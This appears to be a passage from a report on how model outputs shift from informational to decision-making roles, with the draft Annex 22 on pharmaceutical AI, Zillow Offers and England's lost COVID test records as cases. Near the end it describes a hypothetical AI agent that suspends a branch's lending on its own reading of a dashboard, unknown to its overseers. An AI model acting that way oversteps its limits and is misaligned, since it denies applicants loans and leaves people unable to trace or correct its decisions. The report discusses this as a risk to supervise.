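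Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026), but its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting put publication in early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft on 4 November 2026.

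PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they do not change during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). Models that keep learning, models with probabilistic outputs, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, a qualified person must ensure that generative AI outputs are suitable.

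Under the draft, a camera system that ejects cracked vials would count as critical and could not keep learning from the vials it rejects. The manufacturer could still train a new version separately and install it after evaluating the change. The requirement that identical inputs give identical results has a limited effect on errors, because two photographs of the same vial are rarely identical. A deterministic model can reject a vial in one photograph and accept it in the next.

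The draft treats human review differently from the AI Act, under which adding a reviewer does not lower a system's risk class. Sections 3.3 and 10.5 allow a manufacturer to test a model less when its output is advisory and an operator makes the decision. The manufacturer must then define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as in any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review or test every output.

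Several other sections bear on the problems described above:

- **No decrease (4.3).** The acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. A factory therefore has to measure how well its inspectors perform before it replaces them. The draft does not explain how to treat a model that catches more defective vials than they did but also rejects more good ones.
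- **Enough test data (5.2).** Each group of test cases, such as one type of defect, has to be large enough for statistical confidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model catches at least 98% of one type, a manufacturer needs about 149 examples without a single miss.
- **"Undecided" results (9.2).** Manufacturers should consider having the model flag cases in which its confidence is very low. If inspectors receive those cases, the flag works as a referral band.
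- **Changes (10.1, 10.3 and 10.4).** A change to the model, the process or the objects it examines, such as vials from a new supplier, requires a decision on retesting. The manufacturer also has to monitor performance and input data, which could reveal the kind of drift that Pfab and Rothering found.

Monitoring can find errors that are invisible in single cases. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each report of a departure from procedure. The quality team approved the proposals one by one, and each looked plausible. A review of several months' results then showed that one site's reports were never rated "high". The developers had trained the tool on records from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool associated with high risk. This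 is a single consultant's account of how an informational trend revealed a fault that reviewers of advisory outputs had missed.

The ban on adaptive and probabilistic models may be changed or dropped. ISPE, an industry association, asked the drafters to set expectations for such models instead of excluding them. At a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate these models, and whether using them for some critical decisions would be unacceptable under any combination of safeguards and oversight. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions.

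The US FDA has taken a stricter position on review. Its April 2026 warning letter told a drug manufacturer that an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). Read literally, this would rule out a gating role for such agents. But the company had used AI to write specifications and procedures, and it is unclear whether the FDA would apply the same requirement to a camera that inspects vials, like the one in its own Drug B example.

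### A scrapped part, a stopped line and a released batch

A wrong decision on a production line can be easy or impossible to undo, depending on the action that follows the score.

| Wrong decision | What the factory can still recover | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapping a good part | The part, until someone destroys it | The cost of handling and checking it |
| Stopping a sound line | Production, by restarting | Lost time, and any material that spoils during the stop |
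| Releasing a bad batch | Units that nobody has used yet | Harm from units already in use |

A factory that scraps a good part loses at most the value of the part and the cost of disposal. It can keep the decision reversible by storing rejects for a week before crushing them. If it discovers within that week that the inspection camera's lens was dirty, it can clean the lens and inspect the stored parts again.

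Many factories can restart a line easily, but a stop can ruin whatever is in an oven or a filling machine. The rule that stops the line therefore needs a limit that normal production rarely reaches. In the million-part example, the system rejects about 11 of every 1,000 parts. A rule that stops the line after 25 rejects in a block of 1,000 would cause a false stop about once in five million parts. If a broken tool made 3% of the parts defective, the system would reject about 39 in 1,000, and the rule would almost certainly stop the line. The rule would not stop the line if the normal defect rate doubled, so engineers still need to watch the trend.

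Releasing a faulty batch is the hardest error to correct. If a manufacturer releases 10,000 faulty vials and hospitals use 6,000 before the recall, even a perfect recall brings back only 4,000. A wrong release may injure patients, while a wrong hold usually delays the batch by a few days, so the manufacturer can let the software hold a batch automatically but not release one. If the medicine is scarce, however, holding a good batch can also harm patients, so the manufacturer needs someone available at short notice to review the hold.

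## Dashboards

A dashboard is a screen that shows an organisation's regularly updated figures and charts. Most of these figures start out informational, like a factory's chart of rejected parts or the average credit score shown to a bank's finance department. A figure can later start to affect decisions about individual people even though the screen and the model behind it stay the same, and the team that publishes it may not find out.

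### From a chart to an automatic action

Suppose a bank has 100 branches, and a dashboard shows the share of each branch's new borrowers that a model predicts will default. The risk team publishes the figure so that managers can follow trends.

A regional manager then asks for an email whenever a branch goes above 5%. The email contains no recommendation, but it determines which branches she examines, so the figure now gates her attention. She may stop opening the chart because she trusts the alert. A branch that stays at 4.9% for two years could then get less attention than before the alert existed.

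Next, head office makes 5% a target for branch managers. Head office now uses the figure to evaluate their work, which makes it advisory for their bonuses, or gating if a formula sets the bonus automatically. The target also gives managers a reason to lower the figure. They can do this by refusing risky applicants, which lowers the real default rate too. They can also overstate applicants' incomes, which lowers only the prediction, so the chart shows an improvement while the loans stay as risky as before.

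An analyst copies the figures into a spreadsheet to plan next year's staffing. The copy doesn't change when the risk team corrects the original, and the team can't warn the analyst because he is an undeclared consumer, someone it doesn't know is using the figures. Finally, an engineer writes a rule that suspends new lending at any branch whose figure is above 5%. The figure now gates every application there, whatever the applicant's own credit record.

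Suppose a fault then adds half a percentage point to every figure. Twelve branches have correct figures between 4.5% and 5%, and each receives 300 applications a month.

| Use of the figure | Role | Effect of the fault | Who knows about this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Informational | All the lines move up slightly | The risk team |
| Alert | Gating for which branches the manager examines | 12 unnecessary emails | The manager and whoever set up the alert |
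| Target | Advisory for bonuses | 12 managers seem to have missed the target | Head office and the branches |
| Copy in a spreadsheet | Depends on the spreadsheet | The staffing plan stays wrong after the correction | The analyst |
| Automatic suspension | Gating for new loans | 12 branches turn away 3,600 applicants a month | The engineer, and soon the branches |

Each of these people made a fairly ordinary request, and none of them had to ask the risk team whether the figure was accurate enough for the new use. If the team required programs to register before reading the figure, it would learn about the suspension rule, but not about an analyst who copies numbers from the screen by hand.

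### Zillow's home-value estimate

Zillow, an American property website, publicly changed how it used the Zestimate, the estimate of a home's value that it has published since 2006. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, repaired and resold homes. Owners typically filled in a questionnaire and received an initial offer within several days, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas broadcaster.

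On 25 February, Zillow (2021) announced that it would use the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for some homes in more than 20 cities. Owners of those homes could skip the questionnaire. The offers covered more than 500,000 properties, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021).

The figure on an eligible home's page now had three roles. It was still informational for a curious neighbour. It was gating for the opening offer, because the website displayed the offer automatically. It was advisory for the purchase, because the owner had to accept and Zillow then sent an inspector to check its information about the home.

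The announcement gave the Zestimate's median error as 1.9% for homes on the market. Zillow's annual report for 2021, *Form 10-K*, gives 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Owners considering a cash offer had often not listed their homes yet, so the larger figure may be a better guide to the error for those homes. Zillow might have avoided some of that error by choosing eligible homes whose values were easier to estimate.

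The change of use also made the same errors more expensive. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and half of them are larger than 7.26% in either direction. Across many homes, the high and low estimates cancel out, so they give a good average for a city. But a buyer who offers the estimate as a price will tend to overpay, because owners who know what their homes are worth will accept the high offers and reject the low ones. If they accept only offers above the true value, the buyer overpays by 8.6% on average, or about $34,000 on a $400,000 home.

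Economists call this adverse selection. Darden's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business school teaching case, presents it as one possible reason Zillow Offers failed. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because some owners accept a low price for a quick sale and an inspection can correct some mistakes.

### Separating the estimate from the purchases

On 2 November, about eight months after the announcement, Zillow (2021) said it would close Zillow Offers. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in that quarter. Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2* shows that the value of its unsold homes had risen from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months.

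Zillow's write-downs for 2021 came to $407.9 million, below the $544 million to $569 million implied by its November forecast. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax that year, but that figure also includes staff, interest and selling costs.

The Zestimate cannot account for all of this, since it was the opening offer for only some of the homes. It also estimates what a home is worth today, while Zillow Offers depended on predicting what the home would sell for later. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the November earnings call that the plan had required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. The annual report also names the Zillow Offers pricing algorithms separately from the Zestimate, although both used some of the same data.

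Investors suing Zillow say that its managers made matters worse. According to their complaint, as summarised in court rulings attached to the company's petition to the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026), Zillow had a target of buying 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors. Purchasing managers then raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%, and the number of homes bought more than doubled in one quarter. If this is true, human overrides enlarged the algorithm's error.

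An appeals court ruled in September 2025 that the investors could sue as a group, but it did not decide whether their allegations are true. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

| Step | What could have caused a loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating today's value | Errors in the estimate, and owners who accept mainly the high offers | Zillow published the error rates; adverse selection is a possible explanation |
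| Forecasting the resale price | Prices that moved differently from the forecast | Zillow's main stated cause |
| Setting the offer | Managers who added up to 7% | Investors' allegation |
| Repairing and reselling | A backlog that left homes unsold for longer | Zillow reported the backlog; investors partly blame lower pay for contractors |

The size of the loss does not show which step caused it. If the whole $304 million applied to the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter, it averages about $31,000 per home, or 8% of the average price of the homes it sold that quarter. Adverse selection, managers' additions and a missed forecast could each produce a loss of roughly that size.

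Zillow had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. Barton said it gained 5.76% in the second quarter, and he expected it to lose 5–7% in the fourth. Adverse selection alone doesn't explain the swing, because owners could choose which offers to accept in both periods. It may still have been present in the spring, when fast-rising prices would have hidden it.

### England's missing test results

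A figure can also have a second use that nobody looking at the dashboard would notice. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests were missing from England's daily figures, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). The fault, which did not involve AI, was in the process that loaded laboratory results into reporting dashboards. The Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic* reports that an automated process stopped adding new names because an Excel spreadsheet had reached its maximum size.

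Everyone who tested positive still received their result, but the fault also delayed the transfer of cases to contact tracers, who find the people an infected person has met. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020), the tracing system had all the outstanding cases by 1 a.m. on 3 October.

Officials easily repaired the published count by adding the missing cases to the totals for 3 and 4 October, and a note on the dashboard described those totals as "artificially high". Anyone who missed the note would have seen a false surge. An alert for sudden rises could have failed to go off while the cases were missing, then gone off after officials found them.

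The tracers' copy of the data was gating, because the search for a person's contacts started when the case arrived. If someone tested positive on 28 September and the tracers heard about it five days later, that person's contacts might have infected others in the meantime, and adding the case to the system afterwards could not undo that.

Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, used the fault to estimate how much contact tracing helps. Areas with good tracing normally differ from areas with poor tracing in many other ways. But the spreadsheet cut off cases with little regard to local conditions, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar areas that had many or few late referrals. The first version of their study, *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, puts the late referrals at 15–20% of all cases in England in that period. The researchers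 estimated that the delay led to many additional infections and deaths.

Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a review of the study, calls the evidence strong but notes that cases may have risen faster in areas with more late referrals for unmeasured reasons. For instance, most of the missing cases came from the last few days of the period, so an area where infections were already accelerating might have had both more missing cases and more infections in October, even with perfect tracing.

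The comparison also can't measure any harm from the wrong national total. People in every area saw the same number, so any effect on their behaviour would largely cancel out when the researchers compared areas. Their estimate therefore mainly describes the harm done through contact tracing, a use that dashboard readers would not have seen.

### Errors that cancel out in a total

A dashboard can show an accurate total even when the figures behind it are wrong. Suppose a model gives each of a bank's 10,000 borrowers a 4% risk of default, so the dashboard shows 400 expected defaults. That total can be accurate even if many borrowers' actual risks are well above or below 4%.

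| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,000 | 360 | 270 |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 40 | 130 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **400** | **400** |

The model overestimates defaults among employees by a third and predicts fewer than a third of those among the self-employed. These errors cancel out in the totals, so a chart of the totals would show no error. This does little harm if the bank only forecasts its total losses and the mix of borrowers stays the same. If the self-employed share doubled, the model would still predict 400 defaults, but 500 would occur. If the bank used the model to approve or refuse individual applicants, it would treat both groups wrongly from the first day.

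The bank can plot each group separately, but more lines mean more false alarms. If it checks 20 groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A sensible compromise is to plot only the groups that a decision would affect differently and to require a larger deviation before anyone reacts.

### A colour without a margin of error

Dashboards often turn a figure into a colour, which hides its margin of error. Suppose each branch makes 400 loans a month, and its chart turns red when more than 5% of them fall behind. A branch with a true long-run rate of 4.5% would show red about one month in four by chance. A branch with a rate of 5.5% would show green more than a third of the time. A manager who sees only the colours may praise the branch with the higher rate and question the one with the lower rate.

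A total also doesn't show whether its parts share the same errors. Suppose a bank forecasts losses of $1 million in each of 20 regions, with a typical error of $200,000 per region. The typical error of the $20 million total is about $900,000 if the regional errors are independent, but $4 million if they all come from the same unemployment forecast. The chart looks the same in both cases, but the bank may need to hold much more money in reserve in the second.

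A written summary usually loses even more. "Defaults are rising in the north" could describe a rise from 4.5% to 5.2% in one small branch, well within the range of chance. If a language model writes the summary, it can add a plausible cause, as the later agents did with planted errors in the financial reports described earlier. A reader would then have to reopen the chart, and probably the data behind it, to find out that the rise needed no explanation.

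### AI agents that read a dashboard

In the branch example, an engineer had to write the rule that suspended lending. An AI agent with access to both the dashboard and the lending system could suspend it without such a rule. Suppose a manager tells the agent to keep default risk under control. The agent finds the branch chart, sees that one branch is red and pauses that branch's lending. The manager may not know which chart the agent used, and the risk team does not know that an agent reads it.

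An agent can also miss a warning that a person would see. On 4 October 2020, England's dashboard carried a note that its totals were artificially high. A program that collected only the daily numbers would have missed the note unless the data feed had a field for such warnings. The bank can therefore publish each figure with its date, margin of error and a status, such as "final" or "under correction", and block automatic action on any figure that has expired or is not final.

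An agent is easier to supervise in one respect than a manager who glances at a chart, because the bank can log which figure led to each of the agent's actions, as it can for automatic loan decisions. It has no such log for decisions that people made after looking at a screen.

### Whether every chart needs a review

An organisation might decide that informational outputs need no review because they don't trigger any action automatically. If a bank has 2,000 charts, and a thorough review of each takes two days and costs $1,200, skipping the reviews would save $2.4 million and a year's work for about 18 people.

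For most charts, a review would cost more than it saves. If 5% of charts develop a serious fault in a year, and a faulty chart leads to a wrong decision one time in ten at a cost of $10,000, even a perfect review saves only $50 per chart on average. A fault in the chart behind the suspension rule always has an effect. If each fault there costs $200,000, at the same 5% fault rate, the review saves $10,000 on average, more than eight times its price.

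An exemption for everything labelled informational would therefore cover the charts that matter most, because the label often predates the alert or the rule. Entries in Canada's AI register suggest that many organisations use AI mainly for informational support, so the exemption would also cover many systems.

The bank can first sort the charts by spending ten minutes on each, which is enough to check the access records and ask the owner which decisions, alerts, targets and programs depend on it. For 2,000 charts, that takes about 44 working days. If 100 of them turn out to have effects, reviewing those takes another 200 days, so one person could do all of it in a little over a year. Some changes of use can be found without a search, as when Zillow announced its own in a press release.

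If the bank sorted charts only by which programs are connected to them, it would miss a chart that the board uses once a year to decide which branches to close. That chart is informational, and no software acts on it, but hundreds of people could lose their jobs because of an error in it. The owner's answer about which decisions depend on the chart matters more than the access records. If the owner can't name any decision that a wrong figure would change, the bank could consider deleting the chart, which takes less work than reviewing it and prevents anyone from attaching a rule to it later.

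The remaining charts still need a few automatic checks, such as whether the data arrived on time and whether the number of records loaded matches the number sent. Comparing the two counts would have revealed that thousands of positive tests sent by England's laboratories never reached the dashboard, though it would not detect a badly calibrated model.
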